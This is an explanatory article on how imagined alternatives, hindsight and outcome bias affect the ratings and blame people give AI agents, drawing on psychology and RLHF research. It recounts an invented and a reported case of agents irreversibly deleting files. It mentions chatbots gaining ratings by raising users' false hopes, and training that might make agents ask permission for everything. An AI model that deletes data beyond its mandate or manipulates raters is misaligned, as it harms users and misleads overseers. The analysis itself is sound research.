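# How imagined alternatives shape the feedback and blame people give AI agents

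## Judging an AI agent by what it could have done

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps by reading files, running commands, calling other software and acting on the results. Paid graders compare examples of agents' behaviour so that developers can train on their choices, users decide whether to trust an agent with the next job, and managers or courts ask who should be held responsible after an accident. Each of them can compare what the agent did with what it might have done instead. Psychologists have studied such comparisons for decades, mostly in judgements about people, and have found that some alternatives come to mind much more easily than others. Research on how far this tendency shapes the feedback and blame AI agents receive is newer and less settled.

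Suppose a small design firm runs a software agent on its office server. The disk is nearly full, and one evening an employee tells the agent to free 40 gigabytes by morning. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one named "export_old" that nobody has opened for eleven months. It concludes that the folder holds leftovers and deletes it, along with the only copy of a client's files.

One person who hears this thinks the agent could have asked first. To this person, the agent's fault was taking an irreversible step without checking, and the fix is an agent that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. Another thinks the agent could have deleted the cache, the store of temporary copies that programs can rebuild. This person doesn't mind the agent acting alone and objects only to what it chose to delete. A third thinks the user could have kept a backup, and so sees the agent as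 having triggered a loss that was likely to happen eventually. All three have the same facts, but they reach different verdicts and would teach the agent different lessons because each imagines a different alternative.

Thoughts about how things would have gone if something had been different are called counterfactuals. The three above are upward counterfactuals, because the imagined alternative is better than what happened. The employee could also imagine the agent wiping the whole disk and feel that the firm had been lucky.

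A real accident in September 2026 resembled the invented one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which draws on reporting by TechRadar, describes an agent working on software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a testing environment, the agent treated Windows junctions (pointers to folders stored elsewhere) as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files, and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Developers on Reddit criticised the lack of remote backups, so the alternative they imagined was something people could have done differently. They might equally have said that the agent could have checked where each folder led before deleting its contents.

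### Three senses of "could have"

"It could have asked first" sounds like a plain statement of fact, but its truth depends on what "could" means.

In a loose sense, an action was possible if nothing in the physical situation ruled it out. The server was running and connected to the network, so a message to the employee was physically possible. Nearly every action passes this test, including a telephone call from the agent to the client.

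In a stricter sense, an agent could have done only what its abilities and permissions allowed. Suppose the firm had set the agent to run overnight with no means of sending a message or waiting for a reply. It could not have asked, so the complaint belongs with whoever set it up that way. Likewise, if the cache files sit under an administrator's account that the agent cannot use, it could not have deleted them, however obvious the idea seems the next morning.

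The strictest standard is what was reasonable given what the agent knew. For a software agent, that knowledge consists of its instructions, the text it was working from and the results of the commands it had run. If the agent had read a note on the server that the archive held a second copy of everything in the folder, deleting the folder was a defensible decision that turned out badly. If it had listed a file named "originals, do not delete" two steps earlier, it should have left the folder alone or asked. Cases are harder to judge when the agent lacked information that one more command would have given it. Whether it should have run that command is a further counterfactual, and people can disagree about that too.

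An agent's option set is the actions it could really have taken, given its abilities, permissions and information. The imagined option set is the actions a judge supposes it could have taken. The two sets can differ. For example, a judge who wrongly assumes that the agent could send messages will be too harsh, while one who doesn't know that the agent could have moved the folder to the half-empty second disk will be too lenient. Most people can guess a human colleague's option set from their own experience of offices and computers, but an agent's permissions are in a configuration file that the judge has probably never opened.

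Researchers who debug agents have had to build a version of this distinction into their methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search the record of a failed run for the "decisive error", defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For each candidate step, the model that makes the final choice has to assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from there. *ReCast* (2026) uses a similar definition but requires a re-run, in which everything before the step is held fixed, a "feasible corrective action" replaces the step, and the rest is run again to see whether the task succeeds. Both definitions excuse an agent for failing to do what it could not do. However, a model that judges feasibility from a record is relying on an imagined set of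 options, whereas a re-run tests the alternative.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

People often use these words interchangeably, so survey respondents who are asked only who was "responsible" may be answering three different questions.

A causal judgement rates how far someone or something brought the outcome about. The agent's deletion, the employee's instruction and the missing backup were all causes of the loss, since the files would have survived if any one of them had been different. Responsibility concerns who has to answer for the outcome, which depends on roles and duties as well as causes. The firm gave a program the right to delete files on its server, and it may owe the client compensation even though nobody there typed the command. Blame is a negative judgement of someone for what happened, and it normally requires a fault, such as carelessness, ignoring a warning or intending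 harm.

An agent can cause a loss without deserving much blame for it, as when it deletes files because it relied on a false note about the archive. An employee who skips the weekly backup is at fault even in a week when nothing goes missing. People use counterfactuals to judge both cause and blame, but they ask different questions. To judge cause, a person asks whether the files would have survived without the deletion, regardless of what the agent knew. To judge blame, they ask whether the agent should have acted otherwise on the information it had, which requires the strictest sense of "could have".

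Researchers can use surveys to find out whether people blame programs, but whether people should blame them is a question for philosophers and lawyers.

### The forms a judgement takes

The simplest judgement used for training is a preference label, which records which of two pieces of behaviour a labeller prefers. A labeller is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgements developers use to train or grade an AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each containing one or two seconds of an agent's behaviour. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. With language models, the pair usually consists of two answers to the same request. In both cases, labellers see the alternative and don't have to imagine it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement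 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. If a labeller had to choose between the run that deleted the client's folder and a run that also deleted the firm's mailbox, the first run would win. The labeller may think the agent should have asked, but the label can't record that.

A labeller who rates a single answer, on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down, sees no other answer to compare it with. They have to judge it by the instructions or by their own standard, which leaves more room for an imagined alternative than ranking does. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and treat ratings as supplementary.

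Labellers can also mark the first wrong step. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators read a model's solution alongside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the right answer from there without undoing it. This test differs from Deng and colleagues' search for a decisive error. If the agent in the invented case had misreported the size of the disk early on, with no effect on anything later, annotators following the mathematics instructions would mark that as the first mistake. It would not be a decisive error, because correcting it would not have saved the files.

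Marking agent logs in this way is slow. The three annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it and still disagreed about some cases before discussing them. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to reconstruct its options by visiting the sites themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A quicker judge would probably blame the step where the damage became visible, which is often a mistake. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) argues that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. In the invented case, the delete command did the damage, but the decision came earlier, when the agent concluded that the folder held leftovers.

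Outside training, judgement often takes the form of an emotion. The employee who gave the order may lie awake wishing the evening had gone differently, which is felt regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses "regret" in a technical sense, for how far a segment of behaviour falls short of the best available, whether or not anyone feels regret about it. Psychologists who study blame usually collect blame ratings by having people read a short account of an event and mark on a scale how much blame each party deserves.

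### How preference labels train an agent

To train on preferences, a developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has labellers mark which output they prefer in each pair it produces. The developer uses these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score behaviour so that what labellers chose tends to score higher than what they rejected. The developer then lets the original model act, scores its behaviour with the reward model, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert calls the whole procedure by its usual name, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

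To save labour, Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' interactions and used a reward model to score the rest. A habit shared by the labellers can therefore affect scores in situations that no labeller saw. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels. But if most labellers imagined the same unavailable alternative and marked agents down for not taking it, their errors would all be in the same direction, and more labels would not remove them.

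Models now supply many of the labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased across the whole dataset. The mix of human and model labels behind the latest systems is not public, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Psychological findings about what people imagine do not necessarily apply to models that label in their place.

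Agents learn from more than preferences. For tasks with many steps, developers often reward an agent based on whether an automatic check finds the task done. Such a check doesn't compare what the agent did with what it could have done, and it too can miss things that matter. For example, a check that measured only free disk space would count deleting the client's folder as a complete success.

### Three views of imagined alternatives

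Work in psychology, law and machine learning on how much these comparisons matter can be grouped into three views, although most of the authors were not responding to one another. One view is that imagined alternatives distort feedback, because people judge an agent against whatever comes to mind most easily, and the agent may never have had that option. The usual starting point for this view is norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 account of how an event brings to mind the alternatives people compare it with. A second view is that comparison with a better option makes feedback informative, because it lets a labeller tell a good decision from a lucky one. A third is that imagined alternatives matter less than other judgements people make about a machine, such as what kind of mind it has and who was in charge of it.

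## Which alternatives people imagine after a bad outcome

Norm theory grew out of Kahneman's earlier work with the psychologist Amos Tversky on how people mentally undo events. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer many questions about what might happen, or might have happened, by simulating the situation in their heads. People treat an outcome as likely if the simulation reaches it easily. To find out what people change when they imagine a past event going differently, Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a fatal accident.

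Students read one of two versions of a story about Mr Jones, a banker driving home from work, with about sixty students per version. In both, he brakes hard at an amber light that he could easily have driven through, and when he sets off again, a truck driven by a drugged teenager hits his car and kills him. In one version, he had left the office at the usual time but taken the shore road for the view. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early to do some chores. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have done.

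In their first answers to the unusual-route version, 33 students changed the route and only 2 changed the time. In the unusual-time version, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route. Across both versions, 49 of the 59 answers that mentioned route or time (83%) restored what was normal for Mr Jones. The tendency was much weaker in the unusual-time version, where 19 students changed his behaviour at the amber light and 18 removed the teenager, compared with the 16 who changed when he left.

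Nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that was true. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people prefer "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising from the story. They seldom make "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely, and don't swap one arbitrary value for another.

Surprisingly few students undid the teenager's driving, even though it was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people mentally change whatever they are paying attention to, so they wrote a new ending that named the boy and described him quarrelling with his father and grabbing the car keys from the living-room table. Of the students who answered for the boy's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys had not been on the table. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr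 Jones's relatives mentioned the boy at all. The study did not test reactions to software, but if attention works the same way there, a person reading an agent's log would mostly imagine the agent acting differently, while a person reading the firm's backup policy would imagine the employee acting differently.

In the other well-known story, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before he got there. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of students chose Mr Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights, so disappointed expectations can't explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

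They also suspected that simulation makes people overconfident. A story seems plausible as long as none of its steps is implausible, yet every extra step is another chance for something to go wrong. Their hypothesis was about plans, but it applies just as well to imagined alternatives. In the invented case of the office server, asking would have freed the disk and kept the client's files only if the message had arrived and the employee had seen it that evening, recognised the folder and replied in time. If each of those four events had an independent 90% chance, asking would have ended well about 66% of the time.

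### How norm theory works

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built these results into a general account of what makes an event seem normal. Their central idea was that people judge how normal an event is after it happens, by comparing it with cases it brings to mind as well as with their earlier expectations.

After a bad outcome, people think of other cases quickly and mostly without noticing. Some are memories of similar events, and others are alternatives they make up on the spot. Kahneman and Miller thought people might be limited to about half a dozen at a time. For Mr Jones's family, the cases would include earlier drives home and an imagined drive that evening along the usual road.

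The alternatives people imagine keep some features of the event and change others. A family that imagines Mr Jones on another road still imagines him driving home from work. Mutability is how readily people change a given feature when they imagine the event going differently, and much of the theory is about which features are mutable. Kahneman and Miller suggested that people hold fixed whatever defines the kind of event it was. They also found that people tend to alter effects rather than causes. In one small experiment, participants saw a list of weightlifters' body weights and lifts in which the last entry didn't fit the trend. Of those who corrected one number, 86% changed the weight the man had lifted rather than his body weight.

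Next comes the comparison. Each possible value of a feature has some availability, meaning how strongly the comparison cases bring it to mind. Its normality is its availability divided by that of the most available value:

normality of a value = availability of that value ÷ highest availability of any value

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the usual road has an availability of 10 and the shore road 2. The usual road then has a normality of 1 and the shore road 0.2. Unlike probabilities, these values needn't add up to 1, and one road can become more normal without the other becoming less so. In Kahneman and Miller's example, a restaurant guest tastes the soup and winces. If a second guest then stifles a cry over soup from the same tureen, the second reaction seems unsurprising even to an onlooker who had predicted nothing, because it brings the first guest's wince to mind.

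An event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come easily to mind. The last step is the emotional reaction, which Kahneman and Miller proposed is stronger when a bad outcome has abnormal causes than when the same outcome has ordinary ones. For a later measure, described in tutorial slides on counterfactuals from MPI-SWS, a German computer science institute, people rate how likely the "if" part of an alternative was and how likely the "then" part would have been given the "if". Researchers then multiply the two ratings. If someone puts the chance that the agent might have asked at 0.8, and the chance that asking would have saved the files at 0.5, the score is 0.4.

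If each thing calls up its own comparison cases, as norm theory holds, then anyone who collects ratings may get different results when people rate something alone than when they rate it beside a rival. Kahneman and Miller described an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, in which one group gave a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 an average rating of 9.4 on a 20-point scale. Another group gave 14.4 to a worse bet, which had the same chance of winning $9 but added a 29-in-36 chance of losing five cents. A small chance of winning $9 looks much better when compared with bets that can lose money than with bets that can only win.

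In another experiment, people offered a likely $3 or an unlikely $13 chose each about equally often. When they rated the bets, the likely $3 scored 12.1 and the unlikely $13 scored 6.5. Kahneman and Miller thought people judging a bet alone compare it with other bets that have the same prize, so their rating depends mostly on the odds. Labellers who rate one answer could differ in a similar way from those who choose between two, but these experiments were about gambles and don't show this.

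### Exceptions and routines

In the best-tested pattern, called the exceptionality effect, people react more strongly to a bad outcome when something unusual led to it. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two drivers who were each robbed by a hitchhiker they had picked up. The first driver almost never picked up hitchhikers, and the second often did. Most people (88%) expected the first driver to feel more regret. In a similar question about two car accidents, 82% of 92 people thought a man driving an unusual route would be more upset than a man on his regular one.

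Kutscher and Feldman (2018) replicated these results in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, which put both questions to 342 Americans online. This time 92% chose the driver who rarely took hitchhikers, and 81% chose the man on the unusual route.

Another early finding replicated less well. In an experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, people recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man shot during a robbery if he had been in a shop he didn't normally use (d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). Kutscher and Feldman repeated the experiment twice, with 342 people each time, and found almost no difference in compensation (d = 0.09 and 0.05). The original paper did not print the story, so they had to rebuild it from a description, and differences in wording may have affected the results. Participants in both studies still expected the man to feel more regret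 if the shop was not his usual one (d = 0.50 and 0.56).

The effect is much larger when people compare the exception and the routine side by side than when they judge each case separately. *Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined 48 studies. In the 13 that asked people to choose between the two cases, the effect was g = 1.98 (g is close to d, with a correction for small samples). In the 35 experiments where participants judged the cases separately, it was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.79. Fillon and colleagues regard the smaller figure as more realistic because people rarely meet two matching victims at once. One check for publication bias suggested that eight studies with weaker results might be missing, but most of the corrected estimates stayed between 0.55 and 0.60.

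Fillon and colleagues' figures also raise a problem for the theory. If felt regret is stronger because alternatives come to mind more easily, exceptions should increase counterfactual thinking at least as much as they increase felt regret. The estimated effect was 0.66 for felt regret and similar emotions, but 0.39 for counterfactual thinking. Only five experiments measured counterfactual thinking and the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be due to chance. But Fillon and colleagues take the gap as a sign that it is still uncertain which comes first, and that felt regret may sometimes prompt the imagined alternatives.

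In the hitchhiker question, most people expected the driver who made an exception to feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise the driver who picked up hitchhikers all the time (91% in Kutscher and Feldman's replication). Picking up hitchhikers was normal for that driver but unusual in society. Similarly, deleting old folders might be routine for a software agent but shocking to someone who has only worked with cautious colleagues. The experiments don't show whether people would judge the agent against its own usual behaviour or against what is normal for others.

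### Control

People also tend to imagine undoing events that someone could control. The standard demonstration is a 1991 study by Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo. In its story, a man is delayed several times on his way home and arrives too late to save his wife, who has had a heart attack. He couldn't control most of the delays, but one was his own decision to stop at a bar for a beer. When readers imagined how things might have gone differently, they mostly imagined that he hadn't stopped at the bar.

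Kutscher and Feldman's robbery story allows a rough check on whether control matters, because they varied why the man was in the unusual shop. Some participants read that he wanted a change, and others that his regular shop was closed for renovations. On a five-point scale, average felt regret was 4.53 for the man who chose and 4.32 for the man who had no choice, a gap that could have been chance. In the second experiment the figures were 4.69 and 4.34, a more reliable difference. In both experiments, even the man with no choice scored higher than a man shot in his usual shop, who averaged just under 4. Control seems to add to the effect of an exception, but people also imagine away exceptions that nobody chose. Fillon and colleagues pooled studies but could not settle the question, because they found only one estimate for uncontrollable exceptions.

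This tendency may occur mainly among onlookers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Girotto and colleagues found in 2007 that people who read about a failure imagine the character choosing differently, while people who have just failed themselves are more likely to imagine different outside circumstances. Labellers are nearly always readers. A user who lost files because they wrote a vague instruction is closer to a participant, and so might imagine changing something else.

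### Acting and failing to act

Kahneman and Tversky asked 138 people which of two investors felt more regret. Mr Paul owned shares in company A and thought about switching to company B, but decided against it. Mr George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each later learned that he would have been $1,200 richer with company B. Most people (92%) chose Mr George, who had acted. Psychologists call this the action effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by saying that it is easier to imagine not doing something you did than to imagine doing something you didn't.

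The stronger regret over actions doesn't seem to last. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, found that people regret their actions more in the short term but their failures to act more in the long run. In one of their studies, which had 32 participants according to the technology site Silicon Canals, 84% of those who looked back over their whole lives regretted something they had failed to do more than something they had done.

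Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans. Three supported the reversal, with smaller effects. The fourth, on people's own regrets, did not, because the balance between actions and inactions was nearly the same for recent regrets as for lifelong ones. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the result as mixed. Richardson and Gilovich (2023) have since reported another replication in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that people's beliefs about regret show the reversal, but weaker that their own regrets do.

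Kahneman at first doubted that long-term regrets about inaction were very painful and thought they were mostly wistful. Gilovich and Medvec disagreed, so the three tested the question together. *Varieties of regret* reports that regrets about actions came mainly with "hot" emotions such as anger, whereas regrets about inaction could involve either wistfulness or despair. None of these studies looked at software, but timing could matter for AI agents too. People usually label an agent's behaviour or complain about it soon after it happens, when harmful actions probably stand out most. An agent that failed to warn somebody might get its harshest criticism much later.

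People also tend to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting, a related asymmetry called omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of g = 0.45. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and some of its tests suggested publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

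People tend to see an action as more of a cause than a failure to act, even when both were needed for the harm. In a 2019 paper, *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, Paul Henne and colleagues argued that this happens because people readily imagine the action not happening, see that the harm would then not have occurred, and so judge the action to be a cause. People are less likely to imagine the missing action taking place, so they don't notice as clearly that it would also have prevented the harm.

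When either the action or the inaction would have been enough on its own to cause the outcome, this explanation predicts that people will reverse their usual judgment and rate the inaction as more of a cause. For example, an agent might delete the client's folder on the same night that the storage company wipes the whole disk because the employee forgot to pay the bill. A person who imagines the agent leaving the folder alone finds that the files disappear anyway, so the deletion seems less of a cause. The same person may never imagine the employee paying the bill, so forgetting it still seems to matter. Henne and colleagues found this reversal in stories about people, and again in a new set of stories. It is good evidence for their account, because a general dislike of harmful actions would make the action seem worse in both kinds of case.

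### First and last events

The order of events also affects which one people imagine changing, and whether they favor earlier or later events depends on how the events are connected. When each event leads to the next, people tend to undo the first. Gary Wells and colleagues showed this in 1987 with a story about a man hurrying to a sale, who runs into a series of minor mishaps and arrives too late to buy what he wanted. They varied the order of the mishaps, and readers most often undid whichever came first.

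When the events are independent, people tend to undo the last one. In an example from Kahneman and Miller, most people asked to change one letter in the pair XF replace the F. A 1990 study by Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described a game in which two people each toss a coin and both win $1,000 if the coins match. The first gets heads, the second gets tails, and they win nothing. A different result on either toss would have won the prize, but most readers imagined the second toss coming out differently. They also expected the second player to feel guiltier and to take more of the blame.

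An agent's log usually mixes both kinds of sequence. The agent deleted the folder because it had earlier concluded that the folder held leftovers, but the order in which it listed the folders may not have mattered. A reader who sees the connection will probably focus on the early mistake, while one who misses it may treat the log as a list of separate commands and imagine changing the last one. However, these experiments used short stories with obvious connections, and reading a long log is a different task.

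### Near misses, and better or worse alternatives

Mr Tees's missed flight is an example of a near miss, where a better outcome seems to have been close. Miller and McFarland tested whether near misses also affect how much compensation people recommend. They described a man who survived a plane crash in a remote area and then died of exposure on his way to safety. People recommended more money for his family if he died a quarter of a mile from safety than if he died 75 miles away. Kutscher and Feldman did not repeat this experiment, but they failed to replicate the robbery result, which is a reason for caution about this one too.

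A near miss can make a better result feel worse than a lower one. The MPI-SWS slides describe a 1995 study of Olympic athletes in which silver medallists seemed less happy than bronze medallists when they learned their results. Someone who comes second can easily imagine winning, while someone who comes third may more easily imagine getting no medal.

People generally find it easier to imagine a better performance than a worse one. In an unpublished study described by Kahneman and Miller, participants saw the hands of two card players and had to change one card to reverse the result. They could weaken the winning hand or strengthen the losing one, and a significant majority strengthened the losing hand. They did this even though the winning hand was more exceptional, so in this case the tendency to imagine improvement was stronger than the tendency to imagine something more ordinary. Kahneman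 and Miller also asked 92 people about two tennis players who had each lost on a tie-break. Of these, 85% thought that the player who lost through his own unforced error would spend more time thinking about the match than the one whose opponent had served an ace.

This preference for upward counterfactuals has clear limits. Tourists who survived the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami thought about how things could have been worse ten times as often as how things could have been better, according to a 2010 study that the same slides summarise. They had narrowly escaped death, and the worse alternative had happened to people around them. Someone whose agent deletes a folder of old screenshots might also think first of how lucky they were if they had just read about an agent that wiped a company's records.

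### Options that don't come to mind

These experiments all measure which alternative people choose, but Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman studied which ones people consider in the first place. In their 2017 paper, *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, participants judged whether various actions were possible for a person in a given situation. Those who had to answer very quickly were more likely than those with time to reflect to call immoral actions impossible, even when nothing would have prevented the person from doing them. Phillips and Cushman found something similar for irrational actions, and concluded that people exclude both kinds of action by default and have to think before they consider them possible.

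The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a model that developed from this work. In this model, a person divides up the possible outcomes, samples a few while favouring those that seem both likely and valuable, and reasons only about those few. This is usually efficient. If a friend's car breaks down on the way to the airport, thinking about whether to steal another one would waste time.

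This could mean that people judging an AI agent don't imagine some of the harmful things it was able to do. Suppose the agent on the office server could have freed the space by copying the client's files to a stranger's computer. Hardly anyone would think of this, so hardly anyone would give the agent credit for not doing it. A security reviewer has to consider such options deliberately, because the job is to ask what the agent's permissions allow. However, Phillips and Cushman's participants were judging people, and readers who distrust AI may find bad behaviour by a machine easier to imagine.

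### From human drivers to self-driving cars

Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed much of this research in *Counterfactual Thought* (2016) and wrote about it for computer scientists in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Explainable AI is the attempt to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who build and use them. One method is to tell a user what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. There are usually many such changes, and Byrne argued that research on the alternatives people imagine for themselves could help designers pick ones that people will understand.

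She used a self-driving car accident as a running example to illustrate many of the patterns described here, including people's tendency to imagine changes to exceptional events, controllable events and actions. The example reads quite naturally because "if only the car had braked sooner" has the same form as the thoughts of Mr Jones's family. But the evidence for these patterns came from studies of how people think about people, and none of the experiments described above had a machine as the main character.

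Some of these patterns may carry over to AI agents more easily than others. A near miss requires only that a better outcome was close, and a five-minute margin is equally close whether a person or the car itself is driving. To see a car's behaviour as exceptional, a reader must either know what that car normally does or borrow a standard from human drivers. The controllability effect is even harder to carry over, because it depends on whether the reader thinks the car, its passenger or its manufacturer was in control.

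## The view that imagined alternatives distort feedback

Feedback on an agent should depend on what the agent knew and could have done, but labellers usually have to imagine its options. If norm theory is right, they will imagine the alternatives that come to mind most easily, which may not have been available to the agent.

Training can then pass the labellers' habit on to the agent. People find it easier to imagine undoing an action than adding one, so labellers may judge an agent more harshly for deleting the wrong folder than for letting the disk fill up until the server stops. From enough such labels, the agent might learn to leave full disks alone. It might also learn to ask permission before every command, because then nobody can say that it should have asked. Either way, training would reward choices that are hard to fault in hindsight, even when a bolder choice was better given what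 the agent knew.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but not the whole sequence in which an imagined option changes the label a person gives and that label changes what an agent does. The evidence is strongest on how people judge other people, and on what happens when a learning system's assumptions about someone's options are wrong.

### False assumptions about someone's options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that learn people's goals from their choices. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

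Such a robot assumes that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes slip:

probability of a choice = exp(β × value of that choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot compares many possible goals and favours those that would have made the person's choice likely. The formula's denominator depends on the choice set, which is the set of options the person chose from. If the robot wrongly includes the cheap packet in that set, the shopper's choice looks likely only if they wanted to pay more.

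Freedman and colleagues simulated these errors in four small grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and the robot inferred the person's goals using a different set. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that used the real choice set. Each row covers 24 trials, and reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

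| Robot's error about the person's options | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually ended up with much the same route. When the person had the best option, leaving out options and adding them had exactly opposite effects. Freedman and colleagues explained this by proving that if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns the robot's loss into an equal gain. The losses therefore average zero as long as each error is as likely as its reverse.

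That proof is not very reassuring if people share a habit, because a habit makes errors in one direction more common. Freedman and colleagues tried one example, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. It lost 0.67 points as a result.

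The severe losses, up to 24.7 points in a single trial, came when the robot's assumed set of options included some the person didn't have and omitted some they did, and the person lacked the best option. The person's choice can then be the worst of all the options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter and safer routes were available, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes and a lot of lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large choice set, which makes this combination less likely.

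Their robots misjudged a person's options. A labeller can make the reverse mistake and misjudge the agent's options, though their study did not test this. A reward model is trained only on which behaviour the labeller approves of, not on what the labeller thought was possible. If the labeller faults the agent for not taking an option it never had, the model therefore learns to give a lower score to what the agent did.

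Suppose the agent on the office server can't send messages or delete the cache, and can't tell whether any other folder is safe to delete. Its best option is to stop and report that it couldn't free the space. A labeller who thinks it could have cleared the cache may see this as giving up, and prefer a run in which the agent deleted an unfamiliar folder without causing harm. The best available choice would then look like the worst, much as in Freedman and colleagues' severe case, and training would push the agent away from it. But a false belief about options doesn't always change a preference label. If the labeller wrongly thinks the agent could have asked in both runs, they may fault both equally for not asking.

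### Knowing how it turned out

Labellers who see how a run ended know something the agent didn't. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the account without an ending. Four other groups each read a different ending and were told it was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

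In Fischhoff's experiments, people gave an ending higher odds if they believed it had happened, and they thought the facts that pointed towards it were more relevant. Even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they gave it higher odds than people who really didn't know. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Someone who has just learned that "export_old" held the only copy of a client's files may feel that the word "export" should have been a warning, and forget how convincing eleven months of disuse would have seemed that evening.

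Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that outcomes affect people's judgements even when the odds are stated. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as better if the man survived than if he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. They showed this outcome bias even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. Sriraj Aiyer, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found the bias again.

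Baron and Hershey also asked participants to judge gamblers who chose one bet over another. Participants thought better of a gambler's decision when the rejected bet turned out badly than when it turned out well. They were comparing the choice with how the other bet would have turned out, which the gambler couldn't have known.

Hindsight bias affects what a labeller thinks the agent should have foreseen. Outcome bias can lower a rating even when the labeller accepts that the agent couldn't have foreseen the result. Both would make training feedback depend partly on luck. There is evidence that hiding the outcome from labellers, an obvious remedy, can make feedback worse.

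### Training with simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that labellers often know too little about the consequences of the responses they rate. When people rate a chatbot's advice straight away, they have to predict how well the advice will work, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. It can therefore earn a high rating by making people too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues propose that before evaluators rate a conversation, they see a simulation of its consequences. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out. The simulation doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the options, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. According to their analysis, this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

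They tested the idea mainly in an imaginary online shop. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result by what the customer bought:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer who bought something unsuitable scored −1.
- A customer who bought something suitable scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

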